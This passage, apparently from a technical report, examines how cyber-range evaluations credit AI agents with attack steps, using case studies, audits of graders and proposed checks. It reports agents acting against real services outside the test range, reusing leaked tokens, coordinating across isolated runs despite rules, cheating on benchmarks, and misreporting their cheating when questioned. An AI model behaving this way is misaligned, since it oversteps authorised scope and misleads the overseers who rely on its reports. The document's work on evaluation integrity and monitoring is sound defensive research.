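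Faults can also affect the monitoring without changing the network. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tested AI defenders against an automated attacker called Lore. The researchers had meant to install monitoring software on the machine where Lore entered the network, but because of a technical mistake it was missing for the whole evaluation, and nobody noticed until afterwards.

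A second fault affected the step in which the attacker tries to connect to other parts of the network. The system that translated logged events into attack steps never matched any event to this step, so the defender missed it every time. The researchers were studying defence and didn't score Lore's route. But a scorer who relied on the same translated events would see an attacker appear in a new part of the network without having made the connection.

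The Zero Energy fault could produce nearly the same record, with access deep in the network and no sign of the step that should have come first. In the defender study, filling the gap with the expected connection would often be correct, because the attacker had to make that connection and the monitoring missed it. On Zero Energy, filling the gap would credit the agent with a break-in it could have skipped. A scorer can't tell the two cases apart from the gap alone, so a rule that always fills gaps or always leaves them empty will be wrong in one of them.

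### How much a single case can establish

One well-described case is enough to prove that a fault can occur and to explain how it works. Zero Energy shows that an expert design review doesn't rule out unmodelled edges, because the fault was in a router's configuration and the review covered only the design. The o1 case proves that a model can produce a genuine flag when the intended route doesn't exist.

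These cases can't be used to estimate how often such faults happen. OpenAI described one example from a set of more than a hundred challenges, but it called the example noteworthy and didn't say how many similar ones there were. It came closer to giving a frequency in a footnote, where it said that most of o1-preview's solutions to the collegiate and professional challenges were shortcuts that the contest organisers hadn't foreseen. Those shortcuts are unplanned edges in the challenges themselves rather than faults in the test equipment. There were also few solutions, since the version with safety training solved none of the collegiate challenges and 2.5% of the professional ones.

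The cases also don't show how often scorers credit the wrong edge. AISI and OpenAI were checking whether a model reached a goal, and the false routes described above are inferences about what another scorer would have done with the same runs. To test those inferences, someone would have to give the run records to scorers who didn't know about the fault and count the edges they credited wrongly.

Published cases probably also overrepresent dramatic faults. The unsolvable task led to a security alert, and the o1 model restarted part of its own test. If either model had given up instead, the result might have looked like any other failure. A default password that someone forgot to change would be even harder to notice.

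## Case reports: leftover state and agents running at the same time

Even on a range without faults, an agent can get credit for a step another agent took. In June 2026, RAND reported that one AI model had built on a different model's progress. A month later, agents in an AISI test reused accounts another agent had left on the public internet. Both cases concern access, and neither organisation reports a scoring error.

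### One model builds on another's progress

In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 participants attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with access to AI tools. As a follow-up, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The models solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

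RAND calls what the second model did a piggy-back attack and focuses mainly on what this means outside tests. If a company has only partly patched a system or hasn't fully dealt with an intrusion, an agent might get in faster and more cheaply than benchmarks suggest.

An evaluator can no longer use the second model's time and cost to measure the whole task. Suppose the first model on the example network takes 40 minutes to get through the web server to the file server, where it creates an account. The second model logs in with that account and reaches the payroll records in 15 minutes. Those 15 minutes are a fair measure of F-M and M-G only. Adding the first model's 40 minutes wouldn't show how long the second model would take for the whole task, because it might have been faster or slower at the earlier steps.

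As in the factory-password run, a scorer who checks only the hosts would credit the second model with all four planned edges, even though the first model completed two of them. This error is harder to catch because someone did break into the web server, so checking the server seems to confirm the false route.

RAND's main conclusion probably holds, since one unaided solution of each challenge is enough to show that current models can solve it. A comparison of the two models on the affected challenge would be less reliable. RAND doesn't say in its summary of the study which challenge was affected, how the researchers noticed the problem, or whether they corrected the time and cost. If the $20 total includes the shortened run, it is somewhat too low, but a fresh run would presumably have added only a few dollars.

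### Accounts left outside the range

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test that compared an existing range with a new one in 122 runs using seven models. The agents had internet access to download tools. In 10 of the runs, they took 19 actions against real people or services outside the range. AISI attributes 17 of these to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two, from a single run, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no resulting real-world harm.

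The agents left each other material that bears on credit. One agent posted public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and other material there, with instructions for reuse, which later agents followed. According to *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, an account of the incident by the risk firm Chaos Labs, the agent had exposed an access token, which works like a password for an account. Agents in separate runs found the token, took over the account and used a shared project page as a message board.

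*Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the reuse from the side of the agent that used the token. GPT-5.6 Sol found a token that another lab's agent had left in public and used it while looking for a way into the simulated network. AISI considered this unsanctioned because it involved a real account outside the range and the task didn't require it. OpenAI doesn't report that the token got Sol any further into the range, so the known reuse is of an account on the internet, not of an edge that a reference graph would contain.

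This case still shows how a record can point to the wrong actor. Models from two companies used one account, so anyone who saw only that account's activity could have attributed Sol's actions to Mythos 5. AISI had the transcripts of every run and could tell the models apart. According to Chaos Labs, its staff screened all 212,840 messages automatically and then analysed them by hand. An evaluator with the record of a single run couldn't have done this.

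Some agents also received a faulty prompt, which led them to believe, wrongly, that they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. Chaos Labs explains that a configuration error had marked the intended entry point as out of scope. On the example network, this would be like forbidding attacks on W. The edge S-W would still work, but an agent that obeyed the prompt couldn't take any planned route, so its coverage of 0 would be evidence of obedience, not of a lack of skill. An agent that ignored the prompt and attacked W could get full marks.

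As with AISI's unsolvable flag task, the faulty prompts may partly explain why agents looked outside the range, although some agents with correct instructions did too. AISI says only that the error affected "a number of runs". If one model got the faulty prompt more often than another, comparing their scores would be unfair even without any sharing.

### Why resetting the range doesn't remove the help

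Resetting a range returns its machines to their original state, but it may not remove what an earlier agent left, depending on where the agent left it.

| Where the leftover state is | Example | Does resetting the range remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The range's own machines | an account added to the file server | yes |
| The machine the agent works from | a file of passwords it found | only if the evaluators reset that machine too |
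| Systems that several runs share | messages in a software store | no |
| The public internet | an account or a published token | no |

Resetting the range can even keep one agent's help useful to another. Suppose agent A breaks into the web server, finds the file server's password and posts it on a public site. The evaluators then rebuild the range from the same template, which restores the same password. Agent B reads the post and logs in to the file server from outside, without touching the web server.

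This case is harder to score than the factory-password run, where the login record would have shown the wrong password for W-F. B logged in with the password the designers stored on the web server, so a scorer who checks only the account and password would credit B with W-F, and with S-W before it. The scorer could catch the mistake by checking where the login came from or by finding the web server clean, but neither check would identify agent A. B's log shows that B used the password, but the evidence of who obtained it is in A's log, from a different run on machines that are no longer in that state.

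Agents can also help later agents unintentionally. *BrowseComp* tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, a discussion page that quotes Anthropic's account, describes shopping sites that turn each search into a permanent public page. The pages contained no answers, but their addresses sometimes contained earlier agents' guesses, and one agent correctly inferred that others had searched for answers to the same puzzle. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* compares these traces to the scent trails that ants leave for each other. Something similar could happen on a cyber range. An agent in the AISI test searched GitHub for names connected with the fictional target, and would easily have found anything an earlier agent had posted under those names.

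A shared name can cause a different error. OpenAI also reports a test by Irregular in which the fictional target happened to share its name with a real internet domain. The test network should have been offline, but a misconfiguration connected it to the internet, and the model broke into the real website, believing it was part of the exercise. A scorer who identified targets by name could have credited the model with an edge to a simulated machine it had never reached. Resetting the range wouldn't undo any changes to the real site.

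### Separate machines, shared messages

The largest known case of contact between parallel runs occurred in OpenAI's tests in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that investigated the incident.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt part of this on an offline network. The researchers put 70 agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, in separate containers and gave half of them tasks that required a key they didn't have. A configuration file listed the message board, and no rule forbade using it. All 35 agents without a key read other agents' posts. Eleven of them posted requests for their key, and the first request came 62 seconds after the first agent started. When the researchers added a rule against messaging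 other workers, 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted.

The gap between 35 readers and 11 who asked matters for scoring because an agent may read a message and act on it without posting anything itself. Similarly, in the AISI test, other agents' material may have helped in runs that stayed within the rules, as well as in the 10 where agents took unsanctioned actions.

### Who should get the credit

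The right credit depends on who created the access and whether the evaluators meant that agent or program to take part.

| Source of the access | Who created it | What to credit to the agent being scored |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier run | an agent whose attempt had ended | finding and using the leftover access |
| Parallel run | an agent in a separate attempt at the same time | its own steps, and its use of the shared access |
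| Helper in the same team | an agent that the evaluators allow to help | nothing individually for the helper's step, which goes to the team |
| Background process | a scheduled job, simulated user or defender | using the access, but not creating it |

Using an earlier run's access is a real attack step, and RAND treats it as a threat in its own right. The scorer should record it as a separate edge, such as "enters the file server with an account from an earlier run", and credit S-W and W-F only to the agent that took them. This applies even if the same model made both runs. The scorer can then count W-F as covered by that model, which did take the edge once, but counting it as two successes would inflate the model's success rate.

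Parallel runs are harder to score because each agent can help the other. Agent A might post a password that B uses, and B might then post a key that A uses. Start times alone aren't enough to assign credit, so the scorer needs the order of events across both runs. AISI's description fits both parallel and successive runs. AISI calls the agents "independent agents being assessed simultaneously", but says that "subsequent agents" reused the accounts. Both can be true, since according to Chaos Labs one run lasted over 30 hours, and another could have started a day later and still overlapped with it.

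Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues let agents recruit others. In such a test, it is correct to credit the team with any member's step, but it would be wrong, when comparing results, to present the team's result as one agent's or to count only the lead agent's cost. Agents in separate runs don't become a team by offering to cooperate, because the evaluators still count each run as a separate attempt.

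A background process should not be credited as an attacker, but an agent that exploits one may deserve credit for a planned edge. Taking over a backup job's session is a planned edge if the designers scheduled the job for that purpose, and an unmodelled edge if they forgot the job was running. A defender can also create an unmodelled edge by accident, as one did when its password change ended up in a log.

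### How shared state makes runs dependent

Evaluators repeat runs because one success might be luck. Repetition helps less when the runs share something, since a password that one agent posts can make several others succeed. The usual correction in statistics treats such runs as groups. If there are n runs in equal groups of m, and r is the correlation between two runs in the same group, the runs carry as much information about the average as

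n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent runs. The correlation is 0 if one run's result says nothing about another's, and 1 if they always agree.

To derive the formula, let v be the variance of a single run's result. The total for a group of m runs has a variance of mv from the runs themselves, plus rv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of runs, which comes to mv(1 + (m − 1)r). The mean of all n runs then has variance v(1 + (m − 1)r)/n, while the mean of n′ independent runs would have variance v/n′. Setting the two equal gives the formula.

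Twelve runs in groups of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, have an effective sample size of 12/2.5, or 4.8. If the agent succeeds about half the time, the standard error of its success rate is 23 percentage points, compared with 14 for twelve independent runs.

| Correlation within groups of four | Equivalent independent runs, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 |
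| 1 | 3 |

More runs don't help much if they all share one message board. With a single group, the formula can't give more than 1/r, where r is the correlation between runs, so at a correlation of 0.5 a thousand runs carry less information than two independent ones. The evaluator needs more groups that can't affect each other.

This applies to AISI's own counts. It found unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, one by Sol and nine by Mythos 5, which is 21% of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. AISI says the actions clustered into a few connected behaviours and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. It doesn't give a correlation, but if all 43 runs formed one group with a correlation of only 0.1, they would be about as informative as eight independent runs. The 21% would then be a much less precise estimate of how often the model behaves this way than one from 43 independent runs.

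The formula corrects the precision of an average but not its bias. Suppose four agents run one after another, and each has a 20% chance of finding the file-server password on its own. The first to find it posts it outside the range, and every later agent uses the post. The four agents then have a 20%, 36%, 49% and 59% chance of getting into the file server, for an average of 41%. But agents use the planned edge in only 15% of runs, because only one agent in each group can be the first to find the password. A scorer who credits W-F for every entry would report 41% instead of 15%, no matter how many groups ran.

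In this example, the average correlation between runs is about 0.6, so the 0.5 used above isn't extreme for agents that share a working password. The correlation would be lower if later agents often missed the post. Shared state can also hinder agents, for instance if one agent's failed logins lock an account that another needs.

### Whether a published score changed

In its incident report, AISI gives no success rates for the two ranges. It also doesn't say whether any agent that reused the accounts captured the final flag, or whether it would exclude those runs from its results. The known reuse can't have mattered much for GPT-5.6 Sol, because removing one of its 35 runs changes a success rate by at most 3 percentage points. We can't set a similar limit for Mythos 5, because AISI doesn't say how many of that model's runs used another agent's material.

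AISI said in August that it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. Such an audit could miss borrowed access if it looked only for forbidden actions, since reading a public page may break no rule. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during runs and resumed most of its evaluations. Those changes should make sharing rarer in new runs. To correct an old score, AISI would have to search the records for the run that first obtained the password used in each login.

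## Audits of run records and tests of automated graders

Since 2025, several groups have searched hundreds or thousands of run records for progress that agents made by unintended means. They usually use a language model for the first reading. Most of these groups were looking for cheating, and none compared routes with an attack graph, so their counts don't directly measure how often edges are wrongly credited.

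### Five models, 475 runs each

The AI Security Institute's July 2026 analysis covers cyber tasks in which an agent must find a hidden flag. It defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives 475 runs for each model, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the count for GPT-5.4. The other counts below are calculated from the rates.

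| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat | Count out of 475 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

That makes 261 of 2,375 runs, or 11%. If the runs were independent, the gap between the top and bottom of the table would be about three standard errors, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would be little more than half a standard error. AISI saw no clear trend with capability and thinks that training methods explain much of the difference.

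An automated monitor, itself a language model, produced the figures by reading each run's reasoning and actions and labelling both the whole run and its individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because of those misses.

The measured cheating rates are lower bounds only if false alarms don't outnumber misses, and AISI's post gives no figure for either. For example, if a monitor misses a fifth of the cheating runs and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones, the two errors roughly cancel when the true cheating rate is 9%. When the true rate is lower, the monitor overstates it.

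The table also counts attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. To the best of AISI's knowledge, its manual reviews have kept successful cheating out of its published results. So a monitor could flag 11% of runs even if the published scores contain no credit for cheating.

AISI also asked the models what they had done. They didn't consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of unauthorised action in 40% of its cases. An agent's answers and written reasoning are therefore not reliable evidence of how it got into the file server. AISI's questions were about misconduct, though, and a model might answer more reliably if asked only which password it had used.

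### Why a cheating rate isn't a misattribution rate

Because wrong credit doesn't depend on a broken rule, four combinations are possible on the example network.

| What happens | Broken rule? | Wrong edge credited? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the factory password on a permitted machine, and the scorer credits W-F | no | yes |
| The agent attacks the evaluators' own platform, fails, then takes the planned route | yes | no |
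| The agent finds the file-server password on that platform, and the scorer credits W-F | yes | yes |
| The agent takes the planned route, and the scorer credits it | no | no |

Suppose 10 of 100 runs break a rule, and 3 of those 10 earn credit for an edge the agent didn't use. In 20 of the other 90, the agent tries the factory password and the scorer wrongly credits W-F. The cheating rate is 10%, but the scorer gets the route wrong in 23% of runs. Throwing out every run that broke a rule barely helps, because 20 of the remaining 90 routes, or 22%, are still wrong.

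In the *Background* to a 2025 investigation, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. Under this wider definition, logging in with the factory password is cheating because the evaluator didn't intend that solution. It still isn't a misattribution if the scorer correctly records it as S-F.

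### Cybench, counted twice

CAISI searched records that it had collected for other purposes. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, it found four runs, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, in which the model solved a challenge by looking up a flag or walkthrough online. Failed attempts at shortcuts were far more common. Every model tried at least once to guess a flag from clues in the prompt, but no guess worked. Some models also edited their local copy of a target's source code to remove its protections, which did not affect the real target.

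A newer test, *Every Model Cheats* (July 2026), found much more cheating. It covers 22 models from seven providers on 23 Cybench challenges. Each model attempted each challenge with no warning against cheating, a standard warning and a severe warning, for a total of 1,518 runs. A language model judged every run, a program checked the evidence, a further step reconciled the two, and people reviewed the result. The paper reports that, without a warning, 37.1% of passes involved cheating and 21 of the 22 models cheated.

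The paper contrasts its figure, 37.1% of passing runs, with earlier Cybench audits that found cheating in 0.3% to 3.4% of all runs. If the agents passed half their attempts, 37.1% of passes would be about 19% of all runs. That is still several times the older figures, so the different denominators probably explain only part of the gap.

Under the severe warning, eight models still passed by cheating, and they moved from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. Probing could be harder for a scorer to spot than a web search for a walkthrough, which is conspicuous in a transcript. A login with a password taken from the infrastructure may look like any other login.

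### The right effect from the wrong flaw

Among CAISI's findings, the closest to a wrongly credited edge came from CVE-Bench, where an agent has to exploit a particular known flaw in a server. The grader checks the server for a specified effect, such as a new file or a crash, and does not monitor the attack itself.

In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a flaw that sends the server into an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with data until the server stopped responding, and the grader passed it. The agent did cause the outage, but the pass was meant to show that it had exploited the flaw. CAISI found successful bypasses by five models on its internal version of the benchmark, and several models bypassed some of the same tasks.

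In these documented cases, a grader credited the wrong means for a single step, not for a route. CAISI presents its charts as detections by its current tool and does not claim that they measure how often models behave this way.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a tool that gives three language models the transcript, a list of known cheating methods with examples, the original score and the intended solution. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported detections averaging at least 5. Averaging reduces the effect of one model's mistakes, but it can also exclude a correct detection made by only one model. If one model rates a real bypass 10 and the other two rate it 2, the average is 4.7 and the bypass goes unreported. People checked every success that CAISI reported.

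Showing reviewers the intended solution made them noticeably more reliable. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes one way to make early reviewers overzealous, which was to have them flag any successful solution that differed from the expected one. A reviewer with that instruction has a good chance of catching S-F, because the factory password differs from the expected solution even if no one anticipated it. Without such an instruction, a scorer who knows the planned route may force the agent's steps to fit it.

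CAISI also changed the task prompt to tell agents that they must exploit the named flaw, and that causing the effect in another way counts as a failure. This rule is enough to score an attempt as a pass or a fail, but an evaluator who wants to know the route still has to record what the agent did instead.

### HackDetect, step by step

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes HackDetect, which audits finished runs. It distinguishes between whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it and whether that use earned credit.

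1. HackDetect starts from a bundle of records: the task's specification, the agent's actions, the work it submitted and the grader's output. Some bundles also contain a comparison score from an attempt without the shortcut.
2. It reconstructs what the agent was supposed to do, which resources were allowed, what should have stayed hidden and how the grader awards points.
3. A filter picks out events worth examining, such as a read of a private file. It errs on the side of picking too many and labels none of them.
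4. A language model, GPT-5.5 by default, judges one event at a time. It can open files in the bundle but can't run commands or rescore the work. It identifies any shortcut, describes how far the agent used it, and decides whether the score overstates the agent's ability.
5. HackDetect checks that verdict against the records. It rejects a citation to an event, file or line that doesn't exist. To confirm an inflated score, the actions must show contact with the shortcut, the submitted work must show its influence, and the grader's output must show credit for the result.
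6. If there is a comparison score, HackDetect subtracts it from the score obtained with the shortcut. The language model plays no part in this calculation.

Step 5 makes an exception for faults inside the grader. In one run, an agent read a book chapter and stopped without writing the required summary, and the grader gave the empty submission full marks. The score was wrong even though the agent had exploited nothing. Filling in missing predecessors on an attack graph is a similar fault, because the false credit comes entirely from the scorer.

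In a task called hash_join, the agent had to write a fast program for joining two sets of data. The test environment stored the expected number of matches and a checksum of the right answer, so a program could have returned those values without doing the join. The record of actions shows that the agent never read them. The submitted program doesn't contain them and performs a real join, so the score stands.

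The same reasoning applies on the example network if the evaluators discover the factory password after a run in which the agent broke into the web server and used the stored password. The agent should keep credit for W-F even though S-F was open the whole time. HackDetect also correctly handled a subtler case, in which an agent read a hidden file but didn't use it in its submission. The equivalent on a range would be an agent that tests the factory password, closes the session, and later does all its work from a session opened with the stored password.

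Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. Most of the positive findings, 331 of 431, came from Frontier Science, a set of research problems where agents often found the source paper and copied its solution. Those 331 are 67% of the 494 passing runs the researchers audited and 34% of all 960 attempts.

On another benchmark, AutoLab, HackDetect reported positive findings for 24 of 36 tasks. The paper's abstract groups these with the Frontier Science findings as evidence of "exposures and reward hacking", but the 24 include hash_join, where the agent used no shortcut. The AutoLab figure therefore counts tasks with an open shortcut, whether or not the agent used it, although the method is meant to distinguish the two cases.

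The researchers tested the judge against human labels. It matched all 21 labels on one benchmark. On 53 Frontier Science runs, it correctly flagged 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the agent had derived the answer itself. In the other three, the agent had answered from memory, and the judge correctly did not flag them. Since the judge missed more runs than it wrongly flagged, the 67% is probably too low. The correction formula from Lee and colleagues gives about 84%, but 53 labels are too few for a precise estimate.

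In five cases with a comparison score, the shortcut inflated the result by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shao and colleagues don't present these as typical, and comparison scores were available for only a few cases.

None of the 15 benchmarks is a cyber range, but the method would carry over to one fairly easily, with the agent's access taking the place of the submitted work. The filter in step 3 is the weak point, because the judge examines only what the filter selects. Reading a private answer file is an obvious cue, but a login to the file server with a valid password isn't, unless someone has already specified which password the filter should look for.

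### PentestJudge and its yes-or-no questions

Caldwell and colleagues tested their judge on runs in which an agent using GPT-4.1 attacked Game of Active Directory, a practice Windows network with five target machines. The agent tried to become an administrator of one of the network's domains.

The rubric is a tree. The quality of the whole attack is at the top and divides into three branches: whether the agent reached its objectives, how carefully it avoided detection and disruption, and how thorough and adaptable it was. Each branch divides again until every question has a yes-or-no answer. A "yes" scores 1 and a "no" scores 0, and each branch gets the weighted average of the nodes directly below it. If a branch has one question with a weight of 3 and another with a weight of 1, and the agent satisfies only the first, the branch scores 0.75. The weights affect the agent's grade but not the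 test of the judge, because that test counts each question once.

The researchers treated human experts' answers to the same questions as correct. Thirteen models then acted as judges, and each graded three runs five times. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive answers that are right with the share of true positives it finds. A judge that answered at random had an F1 of 0.49.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 overall | F1 on objectives | F1 on avoiding detection and disruption |
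|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 85% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2 | 81% | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 76% | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled) | 52% | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| o3-mini | 47% | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The other six judges had accuracies between 67% and 76%. These results are from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models, so a current judge would probably do better.

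Even the best of these accuracies would be low for scoring a route. A judge that was right about each edge 85% of the time, independently, would get all four edges of the planned route right in only 52% of runs. This estimate is rough because the 85% covers many kinds of question, most of them about objectives. The last column is more relevant to scoring routes, since its questions are largely about how the agent worked. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost completely failed on those questions, although it did well on objectives.

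One rule put an account called Vagrant off limits. Some open models acting as judges checked only a handful of the agent's actions, didn't see the account, and concluded that the agent hadn't touched it, even though they had left more than a hundred actions unread. Stronger models searched for the name. A scorer likewise has to check the whole record to establish that an agent never touched the web server.

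Each judge gave similar answers all five times, so repeating the grading helped little, and Caldwell and colleagues doubt that a majority vote of one model's answers would improve the results. The sample is also small, at three runs, and grading each run five times doesn't enlarge it.

### Has any grader had to tell two edges apart?

None of these studies measured how often a grader chooses correctly between two attack steps that end in the same access, though a few of the results come close.

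HackDetect's test on Frontier Science suits this problem because copying and deriving can lead to the same answer. The judge flagged 76% of the copied solutions and cleared 83% of the derived ones. But a copied solution tends to resemble its source, so the judge has something to compare, whereas two successful logins may differ only in the password.

Caldwell and colleagues saw automated judges confuse two attack methods. The agent was not allowed to brute-force credentials, which normally means trying many passwords against a live login. Some frontier models used as judges counted hash cracking as a violation, although it means recovering a password from a scrambled copy the attacker already holds. Both methods can yield the same password and access, but they would be different edges in an attack graph. The researchers fixed the problem by writing the requirement more precisely. That works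 when the designers know about both methods, but they don't know about the method that an unmodelled edge represents.

A direct test would be fairly simple to build. Researchers could produce pairs of runs that both reach the file server, one by W-F and one by S-F, and give graders the run records with a reference graph that lacks S-F. The error rate would be the share of S-F runs in which the grader credits W-F. With 100 S-F runs, they could measure an error rate of 15% to within about 7 percentage points. Repeating the test with "none of these" as a permitted answer would separate the errors caused by the instructions from those caused by the grader's reading of the record.

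### Checking a label against the transcript

A person who doubts a grader's label has to find the evidence for it, which can take hours in a long run. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026) describes an open-source tool from AISI that lets a reviewer go from any label to the transcript turns behind it. Evaluators first write a reusable description of the type of test, including the categories they want to use. Some of the tool's scanners then extract recorded facts, such as the number of tokens used, without a language model, while others use language models to label what the agent was doing. The tool's report puts these facts and labels on one timeline.

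The demonstration used an AI research task, not a cyber range. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 tried to write a machine-learning paper. It started 79 sub-agents and generated about 13 million tokens, 89% of them by the sub-agents. No reviewer could read that much closely for every run.

Transect can use one model, repeated passes by one model, or several models judging separately, and it reports how well the answers agree. Pilditch and colleagues warn that agreement doesn't establish that a label is valid, and that the label must be compared with something like an expert's verified judgement. PentestJudge's judges, for example, were consistent but still often wrong. If three judges used the same faulty reference graph, they could all credit W-F for the factory-password login, and Transect would report perfect agreement.

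*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), written by staff from AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, sets out a wider procedure. NIST describes it as running from preparing the logs to designing and validating a scanner in repeated rounds. For attack routes, validation would need examples of unmodelled edges as well as planned ones. Otherwise, a scanner that assigns every login to an edge in the graph, even when none fits, could pass.

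Transect's built-in labels for sub-agents are based on the main agent's instructions, which may differ from what the sub-agents did. If the main agent told a sub-agent to use the stored password and the sub-agent tried the factory one instead, the label would describe the wrong edge. The evaluators could write a custom scanner for the actual logins, much as Pilditch and colleagues wrote one to trace which agents had used shared files. Transect's timeline also follows the order of the agent's outputs, not the clock, so a reviewer who suspects that a parallel run opened the session would still have to compare timestamps.

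## Checks that can establish which edge was used

A reviewer can settle a disputed label only if the evidence exists, and evaluators have to arrange for most of it before the agent starts. The table matches six checks to the four sources of wrong credit.

| Check | Default password | Leftover state | Range fault | Concurrent process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan for unlisted access | finds it if the scan tries it | finds some of it on the range | finds extra edges | no |
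| Scripted run of the planned route | no | no | finds missing edges | no |
| Clean snapshot | no | removes it from the range's machines | no | no |
| New passwords for each run | no | blocks passwords from earlier runs | no | blocks passwords from parallel runs |
| Login and process records | show its use | show old sessions and accounts | show some effects | show who acted, if each agent has its own identity |
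| Replay with the fault repaired | tests its effect | tests its effect | tests its effect | tests its effect |

Only the login and process records are direct evidence of what an agent did in a particular run. The other checks block alternatives before the run or test them afterwards.

### Before the run

Evaluators scan for unlisted access to find unmodelled edges. On the example network, they would start from S and try the factory passwords of the products on each host. The login to the file server would succeed, and they would see that the graph has no S-F edge.

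The scan has to run from every host as well as from S, because an unlisted step might start from a host that the attacker takes over later. From outside or from any of the five hosts, there are 31 possible moves to another host or to the payroll records, and the reference graph has edges for eight of them. The scan has to check that the other 23 don't work and look for a second way of making the eight planned moves, such as using the factory password from the web server. Among n hosts there are n² such moves, not counting those to the goal, so a 50-host range has 2,500. A script can test that many, but it will try only the methods on its list.

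AI agents can look for other methods. AISI used them to search its own research platform for unintended access, assuming an attacker with an ordinary researcher's privileges. The approach that took the least human effort had a coding agent review the platform's source code. Another, which took more effort, ran a model as an autonomous attacker in a staging copy of the platform. On a range, each such attacker scan might cost as much as a test run, and finding nothing is only weak evidence that no other method exists. If an agent finds a certain flaw in 20% of scans, there is an 11% chance that ten scans will all miss it.

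Trial runs can also reveal a shortcut. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend checking them for odd patterns, such as agents that succeed only on the hard tasks. They applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, where agents in trial runs consistently passed one type of task that required making a web application contact a forbidden server. The agents could contact the server themselves because it was on the same network. When the researchers closed this shortcut, success rates fell by 10%.

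The opposite check uses a script to follow the planned route from start to finish and prove that it works. Two scripted runs, one along the direct route and one along the route with both detours, are enough to test all eight edges of the example network. They would reveal a firewall rule that blocks W-F, but would succeed whether or not S-F was open. Most of the effort goes into writing the script and keeping it up to date.

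After the July 2026 incident, AISI said it was adding checks that tasks are "correctly specified and solvable by the intended route". The configuration error in that incident was in the prompt, which ruled out the intended entry point. A script run without the prompt could still have finished the task, so someone also has to compare the script's steps with what the prompt allows.

This check doesn't apply to Zero Energy, which the AI Security Institute built with no planted route. Evaluators of such a range can still test the conditions they meant to impose, for example that a machine outside the network can't open a connection to an internal service. Such a test might have caught the router fault if it had included faked internal addresses.

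A clean snapshot is a saved copy of every machine in the range, from which each run starts. Evaluators should take it before any scripted run or scan, because those leave files and sessions behind. Zhu and colleagues describe a case where old state survived. KernelBench, a test of code for graphics processors, left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where a submitted program could read them. Snapshots use storage, take time to restore, and preserve any existing faults. If the file server had the factory password when the evaluators saved it, every reset restores that password.

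Generating a new random password for each run prevents an agent from logging in with one that another agent posted online, which resets alone do not prevent. A failed login with another run's password is also evidence of reuse, since an agent is very unlikely to guess that password.

Separate accounts help within a run too. If each planned edge into the file server uses its own account, the account name in the login record distinguishes W-F from B-F. Setting this up takes little work when scripts build the range, though the scripts also have to update every file and database that contains a password. The scripts can't replace a factory password that nobody knows about, and separate accounts don't stop a helper in the same run from passing a password on.

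### During the run

The file server is the best place to look for evidence of S-F. It should record the account, source address and time of each session, and the processes that the session started. The account and source address are enough to rule out W-F in the factory-password run.

Addresses can be misleading. On Zero Energy, connections from outside the range appeared to come from inside it. To detect this, the evaluators would need a router record of which side each connection entered on. Login records also don't show where an agent learned a password. The evaluators need the transcript, or the records of the host that stored the password, to find that out.

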